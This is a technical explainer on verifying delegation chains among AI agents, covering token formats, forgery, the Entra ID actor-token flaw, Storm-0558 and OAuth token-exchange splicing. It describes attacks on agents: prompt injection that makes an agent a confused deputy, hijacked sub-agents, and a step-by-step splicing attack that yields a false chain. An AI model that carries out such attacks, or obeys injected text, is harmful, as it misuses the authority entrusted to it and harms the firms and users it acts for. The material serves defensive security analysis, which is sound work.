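# Forged delegation chains among AI agents and the identity verification of issuers

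## Delegation chains among AI agents and what a verifier checks

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and take actions, such as searching, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents. For instance, a coding assistant may use a separate agent that only files tickets. Much of this traffic runs over two open protocols. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) to exchange tasks with each other. Neither protocol by itself establishes whose authority the agent at the other end is acting on.

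That authority comes from a delegation, a statement by one party that another may act for it within stated limits. These limits (which actions, which resources, how much money, until when) are the delegation's scope. A delegation chain forms when the recipient passes on some of that authority and the next recipient does the same. The verifier is the service at the end of the chain that has to decide whether the authority is real before it acts on a request.

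Suppose a firm's director authorises a purchasing agent, P, to spend up to €10,000. P delegates €2,000 of this to a sourcing agent, S. S compares offers, picks one and delegates €500 to a payment agent, Q, which sends a supplier an order for €480. The supplier has never dealt with the firm and must decide whether to ship the goods.

The firm is the principal here, since the agents use its authority and its money. Whoever signs a delegation is its issuer, so the director, P and S are all issuers. The director is also the root issuer, because every later delegation depends on her power to commit the firm.

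### Keys, signatures and tokens

The supplier did not see the director give her instruction, so it has to rely on cryptography. Each party holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and a mathematically related public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message, the holder runs the message and the private key through an algorithm that produces a short string, the digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then compute verify(public key, message, signature), which in practice returns "true" only if someone used the matching private key to sign exactly that message. If somebody changes €500 to €5,000 after S has signed, the check fails. The supplier and S need no shared secret, so the method suits strangers.

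A token is a small data record that a program presents to a service as evidence of what it is allowed to do. OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets users give one application access to their data in another without sharing their password. An authorization server issues the tokens used in OAuth 2.0.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An API key, a fixed string that a program sends with every call, works the same way. An attacker only has to steal one to get the access it grants. In 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to pull data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts (Help Net Security, *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, 2026).

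Proof of possession fixes this weakness. The token specifies a public key, and the presenter must make a fresh signature with the matching private key each time. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe a version in which the signature covers the details of the request, the time and a single-use number. A thief who copies Q's token from a log file cannot use it without Q's private key.

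### Acting for someone and acting as someone

The director could skip all this and give P her password. This would be impersonation, because an agent using a person's own login appears to every service as that person. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and the record names both parties. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops the widely used login standard OpenID Connect, describes an access token that identifies the user in a field called "sub" and the agent in a field called "act" or "azp". An auditor can then tell which orders the director placed and which P placed, and the director can revoke P's access without locking herself out.

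In *Overlaying Governance*, a paper from Huawei's research centre in Germany, Ibrahim and Li (2026) use "impersonation" a little differently, counting any delegation without limits. An agent with its own name and unlimited scope fits only their definition. It leaves a decent log, but it can do as much damage as an agent that has the password.

The most worked-out design for the step from a person to an agent comes from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They want a third party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human has granted the permissions the action needs. The user logs in to an OpenID Provider (the kind of service behind a "sign in with" button), registers the agent there, and issues it a delegation token. Three records come out of this:

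- The user's ID token describes the person, and the provider signs it.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and may add its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token carries the user's own signature, a reference to each of the other two tokens, the scope, and an expiry time or an address where a service can ask about revocation.

Any service that trusts the provider can check all three.

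South and colleagues' flight-booking example shows why the scope belongs in the token. A user could paste card details into the agent's prompt and ask it to keep to a budget. The budget then holds only if the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit limit. They accept plain language as a convenient way to state limits, provided software translates it into structured rules and the user reviews them. By the same reasoning, the director's €10,000 limit should be in a machine-readable field of her delegation, not only in P's instructions.

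In the purchase, this design lets the supplier verify the delegation only as far as P, because the delegation token the human signs doesn't cover what P passes to S. Ibrahim and Li criticize token schemes in general for this gap. They say these schemes transfer a person's consent securely but don't address recursive delegation, in which agents delegate to other agents.

The OpenID Foundation whitepaper addresses recursive delegation, in which one agent delegates to another. South argues that the service at the end of a chain must be able to cryptographically verify the whole path back to the original user, not just the last agent. Each step should also narrow the permissions in a way the service can verify. He describes two ways to do this. An agent can ask an authorization server to exchange its token for a narrower one, which centralizes control and simplifies revocation but adds a delay.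 Or it can use a token format that lets the holder narrow its own token without contacting the issuer.

### The conditions for a valid chain

The director, P, S and Q are parties 0 to 3, and their public keys are K0 to K3. Delegation i consists of the issuer's key K(i−1), the recipient's key K(i), a scope, an expiry date, and the issuer's signature over all of these. Q sends its order to the supplier with delegations 1, 2 and 3. The chain supports the order if seven conditions hold.

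| Condition | What must be true | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | The root issuer has the right to grant what delegation 1 grants | The director may commit €10,000 of the firm's money |
| Signatures | Each signature verifies under its issuer's public key | K0 verifies P's delegation, K1 verifies S's, K2 verifies Q's |
| Continuity | The recipient of delegation i is the issuer of delegation i+1 | P received from the director and issued to S; S received from P and issued to Q |
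| Attenuation | scope(i+1) ⊆ scope(i) | €500 is within €2,000, which is within €10,000 |
| In force | No delegation has expired and no issuer has revoked one | All three delegations still stand when the order arrives |
| Possession | The presenter holds the private key that matches the last recipient's public key | Q signs this particular order, and K3 verifies the signature |
| Request in scope | The request lies within the last scope | €480 is within €500 |

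The notation scope(i+1) ⊆ scope(i) means that scope(i) permits every action that scope(i+1) permits. Once the supplier has checked that scope(3) ⊆ scope(2) ⊆ scope(1), it knows that any action within scope(3) is also within the two earlier scopes, so it needs to compare the order only with the €500 limit.

Scopes are easier to compare when they are amounts in euros than when they are categories of goods. Suppose the director's delegation covered "workshop supplies" and S's covered "power tools". The supplier could test containment only if both sides agreed that power tools are workshop supplies. Ibrahim and Li note that attenuation needs an ordering of scopes and that every domain has its own ordering. Otsuka and colleagues report that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes across steps, so a service cannot mechanically reject a step that widens them.

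Checking each delegation separately does not enforce a limit on their total. S could issue a €500 delegation to Q and four more of €500 each to other payment agents. Each is within the €2,000 limit and passes the check, but together they come to €2,500. The supplier cannot detect this from Q's chain alone. Someone, perhaps the firm's bank or an authorization server, has to keep a running total that the supplier can consult.

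The scope also includes the right to delegate onward. Ibrahim and Li express this right as K, the number of further delegation steps allowed, so a recipient with K = 0 may not delegate at all. The director's grant to P needs K of at least 2. With K = 1, P could still bring in S, but the supplier would have to refuse Q.

In an otherwise honest system, the condition most likely to fail is that the chain is still in force. Suppose the director withdraws P's authority at noon, after S has already delegated to Q. At one o'clock all the signatures still verify, because withdrawing authority doesn't change them. The supplier finds out only if it asks or somebody tells it. South calls revocation a critical and largely unsolved problem, since nothing reliably passes a withdrawal down a chain of tokens that agents have narrowed offline. He points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for broadcasting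 security events between services, and to credentials that permit only a fixed number of operations, which limit the loss when word of a revocation arrives late. Short expiry times also help, although he considers them a poor fit for agents that can do a lot in a few minutes.

FAPI, the stricter OAuth profile for bank transfers and securities trades, already requires proof of possession, so a token works only for the sender it names. A supplier shipping goods against a €480 order might accept a weaker check, but it would then accept the order from anyone with a copy of Q's chain.

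### Why entitlement is different

A program can return yes or no on every row of the table except entitlement if it has the three delegations, the director's public key, a clock, the revocation lists, a tally of spending, an agreed way to compare scopes, and Q's fresh signature.

The supplier does not need to know who P, S and Q are. The director's delegation contains P's public key, P's delegation contains S's, and S's contains Q's, so the supplier can find out whose key each agent's is from the delegation one link up. No delegation sits above K0, so the supplier has to find out by some other means whose key it is and whether that person may commit €10,000 of this firm's money.

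A signature answers neither question. Somebody who generated a key this morning and typed the name of a real firm above it can build a chain that satisfies the other six conditions perfectly, with three agents of his own. Nor does the trouble require a crook. The real director may have left the firm last month, or the firm's rules may demand two signatures above €5,000. (Ibrahim and Li call this last arrangement group delegation: the grant counts only if several principals approve it.)

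Inside a single organisation, a database can record entitlement, and Ibrahim and Li build their system on that idea. An agent may access a resource only if a chain of delegations connects it to a user who may access that resource, and the system looks up the user's permission in the organisation's existing access rules. But Ibrahim and Li assume one central domain of trust that all the agents can reach, and the supplier is outside it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that when an agent crosses an organisational boundary, the receiving service typically has no prior basis to trust the other side's identity provider and no way to verify that the sender put the chain together legitimately.

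A record of entitlement also differs from a revocation list. An entry on the director's revocation list settles whether P's delegation has been revoked, because the delegation lapses by her decision and the list records that decision. Whether she may spend €10,000 depends on company law, the firm's articles and the minutes of its board, so an entry recording that she may can be out of date or false. The supplier can also ask whether the person who made the entry had the standing to make it. A verifiable credential, a signed and machine-checkable set of claims about somebody, can bring the entry to the supplier intact, but the supplier can then ask the same question about whoever signed the credential. The questions stop where the supplier decides to trust someone, such as a company register or a bank.

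How much a design leaves unverified depends on how it identifies the human who delegates. South and colleagues require a unique cryptographic link between the delegation and the delegator's digital identity, but they allow an ordinary email account to serve as that identity. This is enough for a calendar app, but the supplier learns only that someone with access to a mailbox approved the €10,000.

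Even if a chain meets all seven conditions, the order may not be sensible. Otsuka and colleagues note that current mechanisms authenticate the agent's credentials but don't show what instructions it is following or what it will do next. If hidden instructions on a web page cause Q to spend €480 on the wrong goods, the supplier will find nothing wrong with the chain.

### How agents authenticate in 2026

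Few of these mechanisms are in routine use. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth 2.0 handles a single step of delegation well, but that no production-ready standard yet lets every service along a longer chain trace authority back to the human who first granted it.

Almost all the available figures on what organisations do instead come from vendors in this market. Otsuka and colleagues state that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, but both numbers originate with the vendor Gravitee. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) draws on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the identity vendor Aembit paid for and helped to write. In January 2026, 52% of those respondents reported workload identities (credentials for a running program),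 43% shared service accounts, and 31% agents that operate under human identities. The answers overlap, so many firms probably use several of these at once. In an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), which had 285 responses and was funded by the vendor Strata Identity, 44% said they "use or plan to use" static API keys, so the share already using them is at most 44%. Only 28% in that survey could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or a system across all their environments.

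The newest figures are from November 2026. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, the interfaces programs use to call one another, and that four in ten have not yet worked out how those agents log in.

These surveys asked different questions of different people, so their figures are not directly comparable. Gravitee found that about a fifth of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while about half of the respondents in the Aembit survey reported workload identities. Nudge Security, also a vendor, observes its customers' systems directly. Help Net Security reports that the company found agents often run on the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who set them up, so the logs show the employee and not the agent. The sample covers one company's customers, but it is consistent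 with the surveys in showing that borrowed credentials are common. A supplier that received Q's order today might well see an API key from the firm's account, or the director's own login, and have no chain to check.

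## What counts as forging a delegation

Part of the chain that a supplier receives with Q's order may be made up. Forging a delegation means making a verifier accept a delegation that the named delegator never made. Suppose a stranger writes a delegation in which the director authorises the stranger's agent to spend €10,000. The stranger has forged a delegation if the supplier ships goods because of it, but has only attempted to if the supplier checks the signature and refuses.

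The terms are part of the delegation. The director's delegation specifies P's key and €10,000. If someone changes the amount to €100,000, or swaps P's key for his own, the result is a delegation she never made, even though she wrote most of it. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) lists the altered token and the fabricated identity as separate threats, but both are forgery under this definition. Its third threat, "instance spoofing", differs because the attacker uses a valid delegation for another agent or user.

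Cryptographers use a wider definition. *Secure Proxy Signature Schemes for Delegation of Signing Rights* (Boldyreva, Palacio and Warinschi, 2010) studies schemes that let one party sign on another's behalf. Earlier papers required "strong unforgeability" without specifying what an attacker may do or what counts as success, and almost every other paper broke a previous scheme. The 2010 paper instead defines forgery through a game between an attacker and one honest user. The attacker controls everyone else and can get her to sign and delegate as often as he likes. He wins by producing any one of four forgeries: a signature in her own name that she never made, one on someone else's behalf that she never made, one involving the temporary keys she issues to herself, or a signature by someone else on her behalf for a message she never authorized that person to sign.

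This last kind includes overreach. If Q had a genuine €500 delegation and got the supplier to accept a €5,000 order, Boldyreva and colleagues would count that as forgery. The narrower definition is more useful to a supplier, because the delegation here is genuine and the supplier only has to compare two amounts.

### Attacks that resemble forgery

Several other attacks also end with the supplier shipping goods it shouldn't have. They break different conditions, and different people can detect them.

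| What happened | Condition that fails | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invented or altered a delegation without the issuer's key | Signatures | The supplier |
| Someone signed a delegation with the issuer's stolen key | None, until the issuer revokes the key | The issuer, from its own record of what it signed |
| Someone copied Q's token or resent Q's order | Possession | The supplier, if the token specifies a key and each order has a single-use number; otherwise Q or the firm |
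| S delegated more than it had received | Attenuation | The supplier, if it can compare the scopes |
| An impostor obtained a credential in the director's name | Entitlement | The real director, or whoever checked the impostor's identity |
| Someone tricked Q into misusing its real authority | None | The firm, when it sees what Q bought |

A thief who uses a copied token has not forged a delegation, because every delegation in the chain is genuine. Proof of possession stops most such thefts, but it depends on how well the agent protects its own identity. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested a broker service that issues agents' tokens and checks them before each action. A stolen token failed on its own but worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity.

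The supplier must also check for replay. If a thief resends Q's signed order, the signature is still genuine, so the supplier has to remember which orders it has already filled. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, relies on short expiry times, so a token can still be replayed until it expires. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) uses two lists of single-use numbers, one for requests and one for authorisations. Both are necessary because an agent can sign a new request that relies on an authorisation it has already used up. The prototype keeps these lists in memory, so it loses them when it restarts.

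Donno and colleagues also show that a system can miss a widened scope. They set up a health insurance claim that passes from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent, and tried 15 attacks on it. The system rejected 14. In the remaining test, they widened what the patient's agent had delegated to the hospital's agent by adding permission to approve reimbursements. The path checker accepted this because it checked who was in the chain and in what order, but didn't compare the scopes. They ran this test on the path checker alone, so it doesn't show that an outsider could get the altered record past the whole system.

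The impostor's credential brings back the problem of K0, because every signature verifies under the wrong person's key.

### The confused deputy

The case in the last row of the table is known as a confused deputy, after the title of a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could tell a compiler which file should receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user gave the billing file's name for his debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

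Nobody forged anything. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and couldn't specify which one it was using. He proposed requiring the user to supply a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user had no such capability for the billing file.

An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it has its own authority and takes instructions from elsewhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version with two agents, in which an agent without permission to do something asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as authorized. For instance, a marketing agent with no budget could ask P to order a projector, and P might pay for it out of the director's €10,000. Under Hardy's remedy, P would ask the marketing agent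 for a delegation that covers the projector, and would refuse the order because the marketing agent has none.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants the instruction in text that the agent will read. This makes Q a confused deputy in the same way, and an order within Q's limit still passes every check. *AIP* states that tokens cannot prevent this.

Tokens can limit the damage. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent that had received its parent's broad token could take all 8,100 actions. With tokens narrowed to the task, it could take 1.5 on average. They acknowledge that the size of the improvement depends on how large they made the environment. They also work for a company that sells a product built on the same principles. They report that their broker "blocked" the confused deputy, but their standard is that a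 hijacked agent cannot exceed what someone delegated to it, so an attacker can still get anything within that grant.

### Three hard cases

Whether a thief with a stolen private key has forged a delegation depends on whose key it is. A thief who signs an order with Q's key has forged the order and impersonated Q, but he has forged no delegation, because the director, P and S made all the delegations that the supplier sees. A thief with the director's key can sign a new delegation to an agent of his own, which is a forgery because the director never made it. The supplier's checks pass in both cases. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker has only a negligible chance of passing as a registered agent, but the proof assumes that the attacker does not have the agent's private key.

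Now suppose that S follows hidden instructions on a web page and delegates €500 to an attacker's agent. Nobody at the firm wanted this delegation, but it is not forged, because S is the named delegator and made it with its own key under authority it really had. This makes S a confused deputy. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracing agents' actions back to a human's approval, likewise lists injecting text, forging tokens and inserting fabricated steps as separate abilities of an attacker. The distinction matters because a limit on whom S may delegate to would have prevented the delegation, while better signatures would not.

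The answer changes if S signs with the director's key. Some firms let an agent use a person's own credentials, so injected text can make the agent issue a delegation in the director's name that she never made. This is forgery even though the attacker never obtained the key, and it is another reason to give each agent its own key.

In the third case, Q orders at one o'clock without any delegation, and the director approves the purchase at three. If Q presented an invented delegation at one, that was forgery, and the director's later approval doesn't change what the supplier accepted. If Q presented nothing, the order was merely unauthorised. This fits Ramil and colleagues' definition of authorisation, under which a user u authorises an agent to do p at time t only if u owns the agent, has delegated p to it for a period with t_start ≤ t ≤ t_end, and has not revoked the delegation. Their design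 checks this before the action goes ahead, so a delegation that the director records at three cannot support an order at one.

The law may still treat the firm as bound, since a principal can often ratify an act afterwards. The director could also backdate a delegation by writing "valid from noon" on one she signs at three. Her signature would verify, because verification doesn't check when she signed. She did make the delegation, so this isn't forgery, but a supplier that cares about the order of events needs a timestamp from someone other than her.

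### Actor tokens in Microsoft Entra ID

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a flaw in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that manages logins and permissions for organisations. The flaw let him forge authority across Microsoft's cloud. Each customer organisation has a separate area called a tenant, and a Global Admin can change almost anything in it.

As Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* (2025), Microsoft's services sometimes act for a user when they communicate with each other. Exchange, the mail service, would request an "actor token" signed by Entra and valid for 24 hours. Exchange then wrapped the token in a second, unsigned record that specified the user. Entra's signature therefore covered Exchange's permission to act for users, but not the choice of user.

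The signed token specified which tenant it came from, but an old interface, the Azure AD Graph API, did not check that this tenant matched the one in the unsigned record. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in another tenant, including a Global Admin. He tried this only on tenants he had access to, and he could not test Microsoft's separate national clouds.

The chain failed two of the conditions for validity. It failed the signatures condition because no signature covered the statement of whom Exchange was acting for, and it failed attenuation because the signed token covered one tenant while the unsigned record claimed authority in another. The administrators Mollema could impersonate had delegated nothing, so an attacker who used the flaw would have been forging delegations in the strict sense.

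An attacker acting as an ordinary user could have read personal details, group memberships, security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted devices. An attacker acting as a Global Admin could have created accounts, given them any permission, and from there reached the organisation's email, files and Azure resources. Stricter settings would not have protected customers, because actor tokens bypassed their access policies. No one could revoke a token during its 24-hour lifetime.

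The attack would also have been hard to notice. Entra kept no log when it issued an actor token, and Exchange could write the unsigned record without contacting Entra. The old interface did not log reads. Changes usually left a log entry, but under the name of the administrator the attacker was impersonating. The one giveaway Mollema found was that the entry combined the administrator's login name with the display name of a service such as Exchange.

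Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft deployed a fix globally on 17 July. On 6 August it also stopped customers' applications from obtaining actor tokens for the old interface. Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center told The Stack, a technology news site, that the company had changed the faulty validation logic and found no evidence of abuse.

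This finding is based on Microsoft's internal telemetry, and neither Gallagher nor Mollema describes what that telemetry records. Customers' own logs contained too little for them to verify the finding, at least where an attacker only read data.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

The attacker in the Entra case needed no stolen key, but a hacking group known as Storm-0558 used one in May and June 2023 to break into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with China. The group's victims included the US Commerce Secretary, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

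The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and used it to forge login tokens. These tokens let the group impersonate users and contained no delegation, but a thief with a root issuer's key could sign delegations just as easily.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was replacing its consumer keys by hand, stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process, and had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

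The stolen consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place without adequately updating the software that had to distinguish them, so Exchange Online accepted the consumer key for enterprise mailboxes. As in the 2025 mistake, the software confirmed that a Microsoft key had signed something but failed to check which accounts the signature was valid for.

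A better check would have achieved more in the 2025 case than in the 2023 one. In 2025, comparing the two tenants was enough to stop the attack from crossing between customers. In 2023, rejecting consumer keys for enterprise mail would have protected the State Department, but the group could still have forged tokens for consumer accounts until Microsoft invalidated the key.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June, and an alert its security team had written fired the next day. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft first assumed that someone had stolen ordinary passwords or compromised a device, and didn't work out until 26 June that the attackers were issuing their own tokens. It then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had stolen the key, but still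 didn't know the answer when the Cyber Safety Review Board completed its report in March 2024.

### What signature checking catches

A signature check catches people who invent or alter a delegation without the issuer's key. Boldyreva and colleagues prove this for a single delegation, in a scheme where the issuer signs a certificate for the recipient. Their theorem bounds an attacker's chance of winning the forgery game:

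Adv(A) ≤ Adv(B) + Adv(C) + q · Adv(D)

Adv(A) is the probability that attacker A wins. The terms on the right are the probabilities that three other attackers, who take about as long as A, forge an ordinary signature. The honest user delegates to herself q times. If ordinary signatures are practically impossible to forge, the right-hand side is close to zero, so A's probability of winning is too.

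The proof depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If Q signs a note in its own name, a dishonest firm could, in the obvious version of the scheme, attach a certificate appointing Q as its agent and pass the note off as signed on the firm's behalf. Boldyreva and colleagues prevent this by putting a different prefix before each kind of content, which distinguishes ordinary signatures from those made for somebody else. They also make the signer include the key of the party it acts for, which prevents one form of splicing (combining genuine tokens into a chain of delegation that never happened).

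It also matters who can produce a valid signature. Donno and colleagues protected their authorisation record with an HMAC, a checksum that depends on a secret key. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one, and the hospital's agent had the key. In a separate experiment, the agent raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the checksum and signed the request with its own genuine key. The insurer's verification accepted both the checksum and the signature. The hospital's agent was a legitimate member of the chain, but it had forged a delegation. A signature that only the patient's agent could make would have exposed the forgery.

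Dantuluri and Sundi also use an HMAC, but only their broker holds the secret. The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Any working check should reject such tokens, and the test provides little evidence about an attacker who has the secret.

The guarantee also depends on the verifier doing the checks. *AIP* assumes that it does and leaves this to conformance tests, since no protocol can force a service to check a signature or compare two tenants.

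If the supplier verifies all three signatures in the purchase, it knows that someone with each issuer's key signed exactly these terms. It still doesn't know whether a thief has the director's key, whether hidden text led S to delegate, or whether K0 belongs to the director.

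## False chains assembled from genuine tokens

P and S each signed their own delegation, so the supplier can check for itself that S received authority from P and passed some of it to Q. With OAuth 2.0, the supplier may instead receive a single token from an authorization server and must rely on that server's record of who delegated to whom. If an attacker gets an honest server to combine the wrong tokens, the server signs a false record and the signature still verifies.

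### How token exchange works

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the standard way to trade one token for another. Their specification is RFC 8693 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols. A program sends an authorization server a request that can contain two tokens:

- The subject token identifies the party on whose behalf the program wants a new token.
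- The actor token identifies the party that will do the acting. It is optional.

The request can also specify a scope and the service where the program will use the new token. The server validates what it received, applies its own policy and signs a new token. A request with only a subject token results in impersonation. If the request also includes an actor token, the server can issue a token that identifies both the agent and the party directing it.

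Suppose the firm in the purchase runs its own authorization server. P holds a token with the director as subject and P as actor. To bring in S, P sends this token as the subject token and S's credential as the actor token. S does the same to bring in Q. Leaving out the dates and the server's name, the token that reaches the supplier contains:

```
{
  "sub": "director",
  "aud": "supplier",
  "scope": "orders-up-to-500-eur",
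  "act": { "sub": "Q",
    "act": { "sub": "S",
      "act": { "sub": "P" } } }
}
```

The "aud" (audience) field identifies the service that should accept the token, and each "act" entry identifies an actor. Q is outermost because it is acting now, and P is innermost because it acted first.

The nested entries contain little besides identities. Jones and colleagues exclude expiry times and audiences from them, and nobody signs an entry separately. The supplier therefore can't see that S had €2,000 to spend, or when P brought S in. The server signs the whole token, which proves that the server wrote this history but not that the events took place.

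Jones and colleagues also restrict how a service may use the history. It must base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The supplier may refuse the order because of the director or Q, but not because of P or S.

An exchange normally leaves the old tokens valid, so S can exchange the same token again with a different partner. The standard also lets each operator decide whether the server authenticates the program that sends the request. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

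### Splicing two delegations

In February 2026 Chiradeep Chhaya sent the IETF's OAuth working group a write-up titled *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. He argued that token exchange, as the standard defines it, allows splicing.

The purchase needs a second delegation to show this. The firm's maintenance manager authorises an agent, M, to arrange urgent repairs, and M uses a payment agent, R, to buy parts. A member of staff approves every repair before R pays. The supplier knows this, so it ships R's orders at once and telephones the firm about everyone else's. The attack then has four steps:

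1. An attacker takes control of S, which holds a genuine token with the director as subject, S as current actor and P as earlier actor.
2. The attacker finds R's credential in a log that several agents share.
3. S sends the server its own token as the subject token and R's credential as the actor token.
4. The server finds both valid and signs a new token, with the director as subject, R as current actor, and S and P as earlier actors.

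R has never worked for the director, but the attacker can place an order of up to €2,000 in R's name, and the supplier won't telephone. If the firm investigates, its records will point to R and the maintenance team. The server followed the standard by Jones and colleagues, which doesn't require it to check that the two tokens belong to the same delegation.

The server would stop this version of the attack if it required proof of possession, in the form of a fresh signature from R, before accepting R's credential. Chhaya describes an easier attack, in which the attacker also controls R. R logs in with its own credentials and gives S the resulting token, so the attacker doesn't have to steal anything.

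On that route, the list of actors is accurate, because S does bring in R and R does act. But nobody with the right to do so allowed S to choose R. If the director had let S choose any payment agent, the chain would be unobjectionable. Chhaya calls both this case and the stolen credential splicing. A server can detect the stolen credential by asking R for a signature, but it can detect the unauthorised choice only if it knows which agents S may choose.

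Chhaya's write-up lists five conditions that must all hold for the attack to matter:

- The system records several steps of delegation in nested "act" entries.
- At least one agent takes part in several delegations and is malicious, coerced or under an attacker's control.
- This agent can send the server a subject token from one delegation and an actor token from another.
- The server does not check that the two belong together.
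- Some service uses the history for more than plain logging, for instance to decide whom to trust or whom to blame.

The attack does not require everything on this list. S only has to take part in the director's delegation, since R's credential can come from a log or from R itself. The supplier doesn't have to read the history either, because the spliced token falsely pairs the director, as subject, with R, as current actor, and those are the two parties the standard allows a service to consider.

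Chhaya analyzes the specification. He reports no breach and no test against a real authorization server, and his scenarios are hypothetical. In one, an agent built for radiology reports obtains a cancer doctor's patient records. In another, one company's agent reads a different company's files on a shared storage platform. He used the AI models Claude and Gemini for what he calls "independent validation", but they worked from the text of the standard, so their agreement isn't evidence of how actual products behave.

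### The dispute in the working group

Chhaya expected the objection that earlier actors are listed only for information, so a service that relies on them is breaking the rules. He answers that people will use any identity data they can log. Auditors want to know who authorised an action, and hospitals must by law keep accurate logs. Policy software may count the steps since the last human approval. A false history can therefore lead people to blame the wrong team even if it never gives anyone access.

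He is right about audits, since the standard restricts only access decisions. His case against a service that grants access because of an earlier actor is weaker, because the standard plainly forbids that. But this objection doesn't apply to the spliced order, which the supplier shipped relying on the current actor.

Chhaya had cited the 2025 Entra ID flaw as a precedent. On 12 March 2026, Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, replied that the flaw had a different cause, an unsigned token and a missing tenant check. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than he had claimed.

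On splicing, Lombardo thinks each authorization server should weigh the risk and decide whether S may bring in R. An agent chooses its path as it works, so the server can't know in advance which partners the agent will need, and he doubts that one rule could suit every deployment. He thinks the agent should tell the server what it intends, for example through a structured description of the request, so that the server can decide. He agrees that the security guidance needs more detail but is not sure that the standard needs more mandatory requirements.

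In February, Chiradeep Chhaya proposed several requirements that servers "MUST" follow. In his reply to Lombardo (2026), he asks for much less. He accepts that the complicated cases depend on the deployment, and wants the specifications to name the attacks so that developers know to consider them. He would add a recommendation only where one default is clearly right. To the best of his knowledge, no mainstream authorization server validates the integrity of a chain, and he thinks this is because nobody told the developers to look. He offers no survey or tests to support the claim about servers, which is the easiest part of his case to check.

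Chhaya and Lombardo disagree little about the mechanism. Both would let the server decide, and both would put the rules for chains in a separate draft. Someone has to know about a risk to make a decision about it, so Chhaya's narrower request is reasonable even if Lombardo is right that no single rule will work.

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who works on a draft for agents acting on a user's behalf, said that fixing the chain in advance is difficult in practice because agents often discover their partners only at run time. S may not know which payment agent it needs until it has picked an offer, and it may have to replace Q if Q is offline. Listing every possible partner at the start would make tokens very large and require the director to foresee the whole chain.

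### Matching the audience to the next actor

Dissanayaka's group was considering a rule that the subject token's audience must match the identity in the actor token. If S's token had S as its audience, the server would refuse to combine it with R's credential. To bring in Q legitimately, S would first ask the server for a token with Q as its audience, which the server would accept only with Q's credential.

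Chhaya thinks this is the right basis for a defence, but he points out that S can ask for a token with R as its audience. If the server issues it without checking whether S may delegate to R, the audience matches because the attacker chose it, and the attacker gets the same result one request earlier.

The audience field also has weaknesses. It is optional, and a token without one gives the server nothing to match. A token can also have several audiences, and any of them would pass, so Chhaya wants exactly one in a delegation. A large service may run many copies of the same agent, each with its own identity, so an exact comparison would reject legitimate copies. To accept them, the server needs a reliable list of which copies belong to which agent.

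Chhaya also suggests writing the audience into each nested "act" entry, which would let the supplier look for gaps itself. But RFC 8693 excludes the audience field from those entries, so this would require changing the standard's format.

### Naming permitted actors with "may_act"

RFC 8693 already defines an optional field, "may_act", which identifies a party allowed to act for the token's subject. If S's token has Q in this field and the server enforces it, S can't bring in R by either route above.

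Whoever issues S's token must already know about Q, which is Dissanayaka's difficulty again. Jones and colleagues describe the field as an object that identifies one party, so even a short list of alternatives would need an agreed extension. The field also carries only an identity, so it can't state that Q may act only until Friday or only for orders under €500.

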